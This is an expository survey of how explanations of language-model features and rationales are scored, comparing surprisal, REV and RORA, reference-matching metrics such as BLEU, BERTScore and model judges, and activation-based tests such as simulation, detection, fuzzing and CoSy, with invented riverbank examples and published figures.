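Here are invented information values, in nats, for the three riverbank descriptions. C is "any use of the word 'bank'".

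| Text | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, riverbank | 8 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2, riverbank | 7 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 3, riverbank | 9 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| 4, financial bank | 0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 5, loan | 0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 6, weather | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| **Surprisal score** | | **0.33** | **1.00** | **0.67** |

B gets all nine pairs right, C gets six, and A gets only the three that involve the weather report. The prior probability of the description doesn't enter the calculation, so B's longer and rarer wording doesn't lower its score. If the target were a finance feature instead, the activations would change and A would score highest.

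The results on real features were mixed. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted texts on which the features were active. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with surprisal scores, 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores. Detection and fuzzing scores come from asking a language model directly which texts or tokens fit the description. On a separate set of 800 descriptions, surprisal scores correlated at 0.62 with detection scores but only 0.15 with simulation scores, which depend on predicting the activation of each token.

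Surprisal agrees poorly with simulation partly because it tests whether a description fits a whole text, while simulation tests whether the description picks out the right tokens. The weak agreement with human ratings is more concerning, and Paulo and colleagues think their set-up could be improved.

Surprisal scores may be less reliable for descriptions of grammar than for descriptions of subject matter. They correlated most strongly, at 0.79, with a score based on how similar an embedding model judges the description and each text to be. An embedding model turns texts into lists of numbers so they can be compared. A description of a feature for conjunctions and logical operators got only 0.43 on this similarity score, although its simulation score was 0.73. Sentences containing "plus" have little in common with a description of conjunctions, and knowing the description probably doesn't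 make them much easier to predict either.

Paulo and colleagues also use the conditional likelihood to score descriptions of a feature's effect on the output. The target model writes one text normally and another while the researchers alter the feature. The score is the average difference in log p(z | text) between the altered and the normal text, where z is the description. Because the description is the same in both terms, its prior cancels.

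### REV: new information in a rationale

Explanations of a single answer have no feature to measure, so they need a different kind of evidence. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) uses the answer as evidence and measures how much a rationale helps a separate model predict it.

Restating the answer would help a great deal, so REV compares each rationale with an empty one. If the question is where mushrooms can be kept fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the empty rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." The score is

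REV = log g(y | r, b) − log g′(y | b)

where *y* is the answer, *r* the rationale and *b* the empty rationale. The evaluators *g* and *g′* are two copies of a language model, fine-tuned to predict the answer with and without the real rationale. This is PMI again, with *b* as background in both terms. If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is 0.59 nats. A score of zero means that the rationale adds nothing to the empty one, and a negative score means that it doesn't support the answer.

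On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, human-written rationales for the correct answers had an average REV score of 0.79. Rationales that a model wrote together with its own answers averaged between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on whether the answer or the rationale came first. REV ranked the study's four types of rationale in the same order as human raters did, while two older measures based on accuracy reversed the last two. On e-SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, even human rationales averaged only 0.08. Many of them just fill in a template such as "A implies B", so REV should give a low score.

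A high REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. Chen and colleagues scored the reasoning that GPT-3 and LaMDA, an early Google model, wrote before answering. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, but LaMDA had the higher average REV score, 0.99 compared with 0.92. REV also doesn't check whether the statements in a rationale are true.

The formula is also a problem for measuring faithfulness because the only information it includes about the target model is the answer the model gave, and a rationale made up afterwards can predict that answer very well. Both rationales in the throw-in example support their answers and add some information, so both could get a positive REV score, although neither is faithful.

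### Rationales that give the answer away

The empty rationale was meant to remove the reward for restating the answer, but *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that this doesn't always work. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, REV gave −0.038 to human-written facts and 0.147 to rationales that only stated the answer, such as "The answer is True." The empty rationale can already reveal a yes-or-no answer almost completely, leaving real facts little to add. The problem didn't appear on ECQA, where the answer options differ from question to question. Human rationales scored 0.284 there, and bare answers scored −0.010.

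RORA tries to make the evaluator ignore words in a rationale that reveal the answer. A small model finds those words, and a second model rewrites them to suit other answers. The evaluator learns from the original and rewritten versions together, with a penalty if it relies on whatever differs between them. On StrategyQA, RORA gave scores of 0.115 to the human-written facts, 0.119 to the same facts with the answer added, and 0.038 to the answer alone.

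For individual rationales, the rank correlation with human judgements was 0.03 for REV and 0.37 for RORA. The REV paper reported good results, but it used other datasets and mostly compared averages, so the findings don't conflict. A correlation of 0.37 is still modest, and Jiang and colleagues note that RORA, like REV, doesn't check facts or consistency.

Researchers have also used REV on other tasks. *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* (2024) applied it to rationales for rewriting negative thoughts and found positive scores on all three datasets.

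### Whose probabilities?

The two sides of the Bayes identity are equal only if all the probabilities come from one consistent model. In practice they don't. MILAN subtracts the output of one network from that of another, REV compares two separately trained evaluators, and surprisal scoring replaces p(E) with the probability under a placeholder description. Any error in one term that the other doesn't share directly changes the score. For example, if the language model underestimates the log prior of B by 5 nats, B's PMI is 5 nats too high.

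Recent work on prompting indicates how large such errors can be. In *PromptNCE*, Woodrow and Piech (2026) asked language models to state the probabilities needed for PMI, a method that works even for commercial models that don't reveal token probabilities. They tested it on data where human responses supply the right values. In a word-association experiment, for instance, 94% of people answered "shove" with "push", but "push" made up only 0.05% of all responses, so the PMI is 7.5 nats.

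The main method gives the model a few candidate answers plus the option "other", so that the model doesn't have to divide all the probability among the candidates. The best rank correlations between estimated and true pointwise mutual information (PMI) were 0.71 for word associations, 0.58 for emotion labels and 0.78 for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another.

On the first two datasets, the main bottleneck was the base rate, which serves as the prior. When Woodrow and Piech replaced the model's estimates of the base rates with the real ones, the correlation of their method rose from 0.70 to 0.88 for word associations and from 0.57 to 0.65 for emotion labels. Ten runs of a simpler prompt for the conditional probability had an average correlation of 0.86 with each other, but each had a correlation of only about 0.43 with the truth. The errors are therefore mostly systematic,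 and averaging the runs won't remove them.

Woodrow and Piech come closest to scoring explanations in a case study of summaries of what 100 programming students understood. A teacher wrote a summary of each student, and the researchers compared it with a generic summary that could apply to anyone. Their method gave the teacher's summary the higher score in 88% of comparisons based on the code that the teacher had seen, and in 73.5% of those based on the student's later code. An estimator that uses token probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favored the teacher's summary in only 27% and 18%. Although this estimator is also meant to estimate mutual information, it systematically gave the generic text the better score, much as perplexity does. A score may therefore still depend on the prior even if its formula subtracts one. Woodrow and Piech did not test explanations of a model's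 internals, for which base rates may be even harder to estimate.

### The choice of evidence

Even perfect probabilities would only show how well an explanation fits the evidence in the sample. Many methods, including MILAN, take this sample from the texts or images with the highest activations. Suppose a feature responds to every use of "bank", with activations around 9 for rivers and 5 for finance. The strongest examples would all be about rivers, so "river banks" would look like a better explanation than "any use of 'bank'", although the second is true.

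Paulo and colleagues describe a real feature whose strongest examples led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the whole range of activations led to a broader description, which also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader description had a detection accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the narrow one. But sampling the whole range can also hide a pattern. For a feature about food, the description based on the strongest examples reached 0.89, while the one based on the whole range reached only 0.54.

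Descriptions that are too broad can also score well when the evidence consists only of active examples. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets. If the score is the share of active images that fit the description, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, because the sample doesn't include the bears and monkeys that would distinguish them. They tested 18 metrics to see whether the score falls when a correct concept is made too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, and weighted PMI, which is on their list of existing metrics, is not one of them.

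Adding random inactive texts is of limited help in catching explanations that are too broad. In the surprisal example, text 4 is the only text that counts against C. Without it, C's score rises from 0.67 to 1.00, the same as B's. A random sample would probably contain no such text, since most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data and few random texts contain the word in question. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that a description as broad as "stop" can get a high score for a "don't stop" feature, and that the problem gets worse as features become more specific. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for counterexamples among the texts that activate similar features. For the riverbank feature, those would include texts about financial banks, such as text 4.

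## Similarity to reference explanations

An evaluator can compare a new explanation with a reference explanation instead of collecting evidence from the target model. The approach comes from machine translation, where the reference is a professional translation and a text that closely resembles it is probably a good translation.

### What counts as a match

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind because human evaluation of translations could take months and nobody could reuse the labour. BLEU looks for sequences of one, two, three and four words that the new text shares with the reference. The share of matching sequences at each length, p₁ to p₄, goes into a geometric mean:

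BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of texts that are too short. Each sequence in the reference can match only once, so repeating a correct word doesn't raise the score.

Suppose the reference for the riverbank feature is "the word bank meaning the edge of a river". Here are two invented descriptions to compare with it:

| Description | Words in common | BLEU | True of the feature |
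|---|---|---|---|
| "the word bank meaning the office of a lender" | 7 of 9 | 0.51 | no |
| "mentions of bank as land that borders flowing water" | 2 of 9 | 0 | yes |

The false description differs from the reference in only two words. The true one shares no two-word sequence with it, so p₂ is 0 and so is the product. (BLEU normally pools the counts over many texts, and smoothed versions exist for single sentences, so real scores are rarely this extreme.)

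*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from ordinary English. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". The paper also points out that BLEU barely penalizes a text that swaps cause and effect, writing "B because A" for "A because B", which is one of the worst errors an explanation can contain.

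BERTScore compares meanings instead of spellings. A language model turns every token of both texts into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore then pairs each token in the new text with the most similar token in the reference, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between their lists. The average similarity over the new text's tokens is the precision P, the average over the reference's tokens is the recall R, and the usual score is 2PR / (P + R). With this method, "land" can get partial credit for "edge", and "water" for "river".

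BERTScore correlated better with human ratings than earlier measures did on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. But the false description would still get a high precision of 0.85 if its seven shared words each had a similarity of 0.95 and "office" and "lender" each had 0.5. An optional weighting that makes rare words count for more would lower the score, because the error is in the rare words.

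A language-model judge rates how well the two texts agree. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to rate feature descriptions from 1 to 5, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In their prompt's worked examples, "mentions of dogs and cats" gets a 2 against "references to farm animals", and "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" gets a 4 against "references to music". A description can therefore get a high rating despite a difference in scope that would matter for a feature. Description C of the riverbank feature, "any use of the word 'bank'", might well get a 4 against B, although it is wrong about text 4.

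The judge is prompted to assess whether the description accurately describes when the feature activates, but it sees no activations, so it can only check whether the two descriptions agree.

Li and colleagues report 81.25% agreement between this judge and a human annotator who judged which description was better in each of 100 pairs. The two gave the same verdict on 64 pairs and directly contradicted each other on only three. The 81.25% figure includes partial credit for near misses, such as when the annotator called a tie and the judge rated one description slightly better. This is decent evidence that the judge can compare texts, but it doesn't show whether the references are right.

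### BLEU and human verdicts on e-SNLI

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) encountered the limits of BLEU early, in *e-SNLI*. They added human explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, the first sentence says that an adult holds a stick, and the second says that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The human explanation for the contradiction is that holding a stick implies using one's hands.

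They trained three models to produce such explanations and checked the first 100 test explanations by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete ones. Perplexity here measures how well each model predicts the human explanations, so it is a form of reference likelihood.

| Model | Perplexity | BLEU | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label first, then explanation | 10.58 | 22.40 | 34.68% |
| Explanation first, then label | 8.95 | 24.14 | 49.80% |
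| Explanation first, with attention | 6.10 | 27.58 | 64.27% |

The first percentage covers only the 80 examples where the model chose the right label. Attention lets a model look back at individual words of the input.

Camburu and colleagues scored one annotator's explanations against those of two others and got a BLEU score of 22.51. The first model scored almost as high, although only about a third of its explanations were correct, so they concluded that BLEU was not reliable for this task. The attention model is stronger evidence for this, because it scored higher than the annotator even though more than a third of its explanations were incorrect. In a separate sample of 1,000 human explanations, the error rate was 9.62%.

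BLEU and perplexity both ranked the three models correctly. Three closely related models are a weak test, but the result suggests that BLEU can rank similar systems even when the score itself means little.

Many of the wrong explanations were nearly right. One described firefighters coming out of a subway station as "putting out of a subway station". Human graders gave it no credit, but the mistake would barely lower a word-overlap score. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) still described automatic evaluation on e-SNLI as unreliable, because people word their explanations so differently. Researchers were comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand instead.

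### What is the reference true of?

Even a perfect match with a reference explanation is only as informative as the reference. The e-SNLI annotators saw the correct label before writing, and *NILE* (2020) describes their texts as explanations of the ground truth labels. Because these texts don't explain any model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against human references applies to them.

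A model can get the right answer for different reasons. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that saw only the second sentence of each sentence pair, and it still chose the right label in 66% of cases. It could do so because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions in the data.

If a classifier relies on the word "sleeping", a faithful explanation would mention that word, but it would get a low score because no annotator would have written it. A sensible explanation, such as that nobody can sleep and run at the same time, would get a high score even though that reasoning played no part in the decision.

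Camburu and colleagues partly address this. They trained a network to write explanations from the second sentence alone, and only about 7 in 100 were correct, so the quirks that reveal the label are rarely enough to write a correct explanation. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the model used both sentences to write it. It is weaker evidence that the model used both to choose the label, especially in the label-first model, where one part of the network chooses the label and another writes the text.

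A label from an interpretability tool can be wrong. Li and colleagues found a feature that activates on phrases such as "rather than", but its Neuronpedia label is about technical terms for computational processes. Their trained explainer correctly described the feature as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, a description that has almost nothing in common with the reference label.

Other labels are too vague to be useful. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found 51 features with the same label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet". For one of these features, they had a language model write texts to fit the label, and only 2% of the texts activated the feature. Their own explainer described the feature as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", and 100% of the texts written to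 fit that description activated it.

### Explainers trained on reference labels

Li and colleagues scored the same explanations against both reference explanations and measured activations. Their explainers are language models that receive a prompt with a question, such as what a feature means, and with the feature's direction in place of a word. They trained the explainers to minimize cross-entropy, the average negative log-likelihood of the tokens in the feature's Neuronpedia label. The features come from Llama-3.1-8B, and the test set has 1,550 features not used in training.

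The judge compared each description with the label. The simulation score is the correlation between the measured activations and the activations a simulator predicts from the description. All scores below are out of 100.

| Explainer | Judge | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
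| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | none exist |

LoRA trains a small number of added weights, which takes fewer computing resources than full training. The 70B model also needs a converter for the target's activations, and the row shows the better of two versions.

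The reference labels score 100 with the judge because they match themselves. No explainer can beat them on that scale, and any improvement on a label counts as an error. In simulation, the two Llama-3.1-8B explainers score only about two points higher than the labels. Li and colleagues describe this lead as significant, though each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the explainer with the highest judge score, scores slightly below the labels in simulation.

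The nearest-neighbour baseline finds the most similar feature in the training set and copies its label. The untrained baseline inserts the direction into an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B at five different strengths, asks for a definition each time, and keeps the best result. Nearest neighbour scores 18 points higher than the untrained baseline when a judge rates the explanations, but almost three points lower when they are scored by simulation.

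Style is a likely reason, because a copied label has the wording and typical level of detail of a Neuronpedia label even when it belongs to the wrong feature, whereas the untrained model writes something like a dictionary entry. The simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels, so any bias towards their style should have helped nearest neighbour. However, keeping the best of five attempts inflates the untrained method's scores, which Li and colleagues call an upper bound.

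Comparing explanations to references only works where references exist. Whole activations usually mix many features and have no reference labels, so the last column uses only simulation. Qwen3-8B scored only six points below Llama-3.1-8B with the judge, but on whole activations it scored less than half as much as Llama-3.1-8B and did worse than both baselines.

Li and colleagues then manually reviewed 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to poor reference labels, 11% to the judge, 18% to features that activate too rarely to describe well, and only about 27% to plain errors by the explainer. They suggest that the automatic scores may underestimate the explainer.

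That may be so, but they checked only the descriptions that scored zero. An explainer that has learned the labelling tool's tendencies will sometimes repeat the tool's mistakes, and the judge will give those descriptions full marks. Without a similar check of the high scores, it's hard to know which effect is larger.

### How an explainer can beat its references

A model trained on faulty labels can be more accurate than the labels. Pepper and colleagues compare this to regression, where a line fitted to noisy points can be closer to the truth than the points are.

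Suppose 100 features with similar directions all respond to riverbanks. A labelling tool writes the reference labels, getting 80 right and giving the other 20 unrelated wrong labels. An explainer trained on features like these learns that "riverbank" is the most probable label for such a direction, and writes it every time. All 100 of its labels are correct, but a judge that compares them with the references would score it at 80%.

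This works only if the errors aren't systematic. If the tool always describes features too narrowly, for instance because it uses only the strongest activations, the explainer will learn to do the same.

Pepper and colleagues left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter that adjusts the direction before the model processes it. They found a larger gain than Li and colleagues. On features of Llama-3.3-70B, 69.7% of the texts written to fit the adapter's descriptions activated the feature, compared with 50.0% for the training labels. But the adapter's score came from a choice among six descriptions of each feature. When the labels' score also came from a similar choice, among paraphrases, it rose to 60.4%, which leaves about half the gap. On a set of features from Llama-3.1-8B, the best adapter only tied with the labels in a test of recognizing active texts.

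The same study shows that much of the training objective has to do with style. About 85% of the best adapter's improvement in cross-entropy came from a single list of numbers that it adds to every direction. Because the list is the same for every feature, it can't contain information about any one of them. When there is no feature to describe, the list makes the model write generic descriptions that look like the training labels. It may also help the model read the direction, so the 85% may not all be style. Pepper and colleagues also found that the input strength with the best cross-entropy was often not the one whose descriptions activated the feature most reliably.

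### References that are measurements

Two other tasks in the study by Li and colleagues avoid faulty labels because the reference is the target model's actual behavior. One is activation patching, as in the swap between the Paris and Rome sentences. The other is input ablation, where researchers delete a hint from a multiple-choice question. In both, the explainer has to predict whether the target's answer will change and what it will be. The replies follow a fixed format, so researchers can score them by exact match, without a judge to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing.

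Here are the exact-match scores, in percent, with Qwen3-8B as the target:

| Explainer | Patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the hints so that about half of the answers would change. Training raised the score a great deal, and a higher score here means that more of the explainer's claims about the target are true.

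Each model also predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. When Llama-3.1-8B was the target of patching, it scored 48.6% and Qwen3-8B scored 41.7%. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. But when they trained the Qwen explainer without giving it the activation, its patching score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%. The explainer can therefore work out most of the correct answers from the text and the position of the change.

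Measurements are also limited, because each one covers only a narrow question. A reader who learns that "the answer would change to C" still doesn't know what the activation represents.

### The case for references

Once reference labels exist, anyone can score a new explainer against them without running the target model. The labels can also serve as training data. Li and colleagues' Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, with 0.8% of the training features.

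Comparing explanations with references also helps catch gross errors. If an explanation is about cooking and the reference is about financial transactions, at least one of them is probably wrong. The hand check of the zero scores suggests that the reference is wrong nearly as often as the explanation, so a low score is a good reason to look at the activations but not to discard the explanation.

If two good explainers differ by only one point in the judge's scores, as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B do, their order can reverse when the same descriptions are used to predict activations. This is a good reason to publish the references' own simulation score next to the explainer's, as Li and colleagues did.

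## Predicting activations from a description

A description of a feature is in effect a prediction about which texts will activate it. An evaluator can give the description to someone who has never seen the feature, ask where the feature should be active, and compare the answers with the target model's activations. Automatic tests use a language model instead of a person.

### Simulation scoring

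OpenAI introduced the best-known test of this kind in 2023, along with its descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. Three models take part, which Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a page of class notes, calls the subject, the explainer and the simulator. The subject is the target model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the target model on a collection of texts and record the feature's activation at every token.
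2. The explainer sees some of these texts with their activations and writes a short description.
3. The simulator receives the description and a set of test texts, but no activations, and predicts how active the feature will be at every token.
4. Researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations, which is the simulation score.

The usual choice is Pearson's correlation:

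r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

where *aᵢ* is the real activation at token *i*, *sᵢ* is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, 0 if there is no linear relation between them, and negative if they tend to move in opposite directions.

Here are invented predictions for the riverbank feature, again with one value per text instead of one per token:

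| Text | Real activation | Predicted from A | Predicted from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, riverbank | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, riverbank | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| 3, riverbank | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| 4, financial bank | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 5, loan | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 6, weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Simulation score** | | **−0.42** | **0.99** |

With description A, "mentions of banks and money", the simulator predicts an activation of 3 for the river texts because they contain the word "bank" but don't mention money. It predicts the highest activations for the two finance texts, where the real activation is 0.

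Perplexity ranked A above B, but simulation scoring ranks B far above A because its formula includes the real activations. The ranking would reverse for the finance feature from the invariance argument, which has an activation of 8 on texts 4 and 5 and 0 on the others. The same predictions would then give A a score of 0.94 and B a score of −0.67.

The simulator doesn't have to get the scale right. If it halved all its predictions for B, the correlation would still be 0.99. This is convenient because a phrase such as "the edge of a river" doesn't indicate whether the feature peaks at 9 or 90. But it also means a high score doesn't guarantee that the predicted values are close to the real ones.

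OpenAI takes a score of 0.8 or more to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active, but adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting. A good score also doesn't show that the target model has learned anything. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* cites work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automatic scores are good even for features of transformers with random weights. The descriptions of those features may be accurate, but the features do nothing useful.

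### Detection and fuzzing

A simulator has to predict a number for every token, although each feature of a sparse autoencoder is inactive on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues argue that a description of such a feature should mainly separate active texts from inactive ones, because a yes-or-no prediction captures most of the variation. The riverbank numbers are consistent with this argument, since the correlation is still 0.99 if the simulator just answers 1 for texts that fit B and 0 for the rest.

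Two proposed tests, detection and fuzzing, need less compute. In detection, a language model reads the description and a text, and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, some of the text's tokens are marked, and the model answers whether the description fits them. In text 1, "The canoe drifted towards the bank", a correct mark would be on "bank", and a wrong one might be on "canoe".

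The two tests catch different mistakes. The description "scenes beside a river" would pass detection on all six riverbank texts but do badly at fuzzing, because it gives no reason to prefer "bank" to "canoe". A description that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can do well at fuzzing but worse at detection, especially if the tokens are common. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

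They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Predicting all tokens at once requires probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which the providers of leading commercial models don't reveal. The real cost gap may be wider than the columns show. The two models gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, but Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama, so Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing fuzzing on Llama with simulation on Claude. By that comparison, simulation costs more than 40 times as much as fuzzing.

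Despite its higher cost, simulation doesn't seem to agree more closely with people. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of 81 descriptions, about the same as detection and below the 0.69 of fuzzing.

### Making inputs to order

An evaluator can generate inputs that fit a description instead of searching for them. Kopf and colleagues do this for image models in CoSy, the test that MILAN did poorly on. They prompt an image generator with the description to produce a set of pictures. They then run the target model on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and record how strongly the neuron responds to each image.

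CoSy compares the two sets of activations using two measures. The area under the curve (AUC) is the share of all pairs of one generated and one control image in which the generated image activates the neuron more strongly. A perfect description gets 1, and a description with no connection to the neuron gets about 0.5. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. AUC uses only the order of the activations, so a few extreme values barely affect it, while MAD also reflects how far apart the two sets are.

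Kopf and colleagues checked the method on neurons whose meaning they knew. Each neuron in the output layer of an image classifier stands for one class, such as "coffee mug". For 50 of these neurons in each of four models, the average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the true class name and between 0.44 and 0.49 for a randomly chosen one. Generated images activated the neurons slightly more than photographs of the same class did.

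The method INVERT had average scores between 0.73 and 0.96 on six networks when labeling hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. INVERT chooses its labels by maximizing AUC, so this test may overstate its quality. Scores were generally lower for neurons in early layers, which tend to respond to simple visual patterns that are hard to put into words.

Generated inputs can't reveal what a description leaves out, which is their main weakness. Suppose a fourth description of the riverbank feature, D, is "muddy riverbanks". Every text a model wrote about muddy riverbanks would activate the feature, so D would get a perfect score. D doesn't cover texts 1 and 2, but the test wouldn't include them. Pepper and colleagues' test of Neuronpedia labels has the same weakness, because a language model wrote texts to fit each label.

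EleutherAI researchers Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose also evaluated the features of sparse autoencoders without any explanations, in a 2026 study cited in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. This avoids errors by the explainer, but the score rates the feature, so it can't help anyone choose between explanations A and B.

### Precision, recall and correlation

Once every text has a yes-or-no prediction from the description and a measured activation, the evaluator combines these into a score. The choice of statistic can change which description scores highest. Recall is the share of active texts that fit the description. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that are active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts that are active and fit the description, divided by the number that are active, fit the description, or both.

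Reading the four riverbank descriptions as yes or no gives these scores, with the real activations used for the correlation:

| | A: banks and money | B: edge of a river | C: any "bank" | D: muddy riverbanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| IoU | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | −0.70 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

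Description C fits text 4, about a bank's fees, where the feature is inactive. Recall doesn't count this error, so C gets the same perfect score as B. Precision penalizes it but gives a perfect score to D, which misses two of the three active texts. IoU and correlation rank B above both C and D.

Many studies show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues show that the resulting score equals recall.

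### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues used the two types of error to test the statistics. They start with a neuron and its correct concept, represented as a list with a one for each input that contains the concept and a zero for each input that doesn't. The Missing Labels Test imitates a description that is too narrow by changing a random half of the ones to zeros. The Extra Labels Test imitates a description that is too broad by changing random zeros to ones until the number of ones has doubled. A good statistic should give the altered list a lower score than the original.

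They ran both tests on real neurons in eight settings, covering image and language models, and on idealized neurons that match their concept perfectly. A statistic passes if its score drops for more than 90% of the neurons in every version of the tests. The drop has to exceed 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the shares of real neurons for which the score dropped, for 12 of the 18 statistics:

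| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | pass |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | pass |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | pass |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | fail |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | fail |
| Correlation, top-and-random texts | 88% | 60% | fail |
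| Precision | 46% | 100% | fail |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | fail |

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU. Balanced accuracy averages the share of active texts and the share of inactive texts that the description classifies correctly. CoSy's version of AUC, which the study calls inverse AUC, fails the Missing Labels Test at 53%, which is consistent with the example of the muddy riverbanks. Weighted PMI, the statistic behind MILAN, passes with some settings and fails with others.

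Most failures happen because features are rare. Suppose the riverbank feature is active on 10 texts out of 10,000, and another 10 texts mention a financial bank. C fits all 20, so half of its positive predictions are wrong. But its accuracy is still 99.9%, because it is right about the 9,980 texts that don't mention a bank, and its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. The true description B scores 1 on both, so these two statistics barely distinguish B from C. Precision and IoU drop to 0.5 for C, and the correlation between its yes-or-no predictions and whether the feature is active is 0.71. In the idealized experiments, every statistic except recall passed the Extra Labels Test when the concept was present in more than 10% of the inputs.

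Evaluators usually report detection and fuzzing scores as balanced accuracy or AUC, so a high detection score on random inactive texts is weak evidence that the description has the right breadth.

Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they repeated the Extra Labels Test with real broader categories instead of random supersets of a concept. The broader categories may be more realistic errors, since real descriptions go wrong in meaningful ways, such as "animal" for "dog". They consider the tests a minimum requirement. Cosine similarity passes, but they have doubts about it because it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

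A second comparison supports using correlation. For neurons with a known concept, the researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and measured how well each statistic ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones. Correlation did best, at 0.877 out of 1, while recall scored 0.672. Correlation on top-and-random texts scored only 0.661.

### Which texts to test on

Simulation scores normally use a top-and-random sample, which mixes the texts that activate the feature most strongly with texts chosen at random. This is because a purely random sample would need to be enormous to include enough active texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random test set would probably contain neither, so the feature would never activate and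 the test could not show whether a description of it is right.

But the mixture makes correlation behave more like recall, and EleutherAI criticizes simulation scoring for this bias. For the riverbank feature, the gap between B and C depends on text 4, as it does with surprisal scores. If another weather report replaces text 4, the correlation for C rises from 0.70 to 0.99, the same as for B.

The original GPT-2 scores have this problem. Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in and found high error rates. Oikarinen and colleagues say the top-and-random sampling explains why descriptions with very high correlations got fairly low F1 scores in that study.

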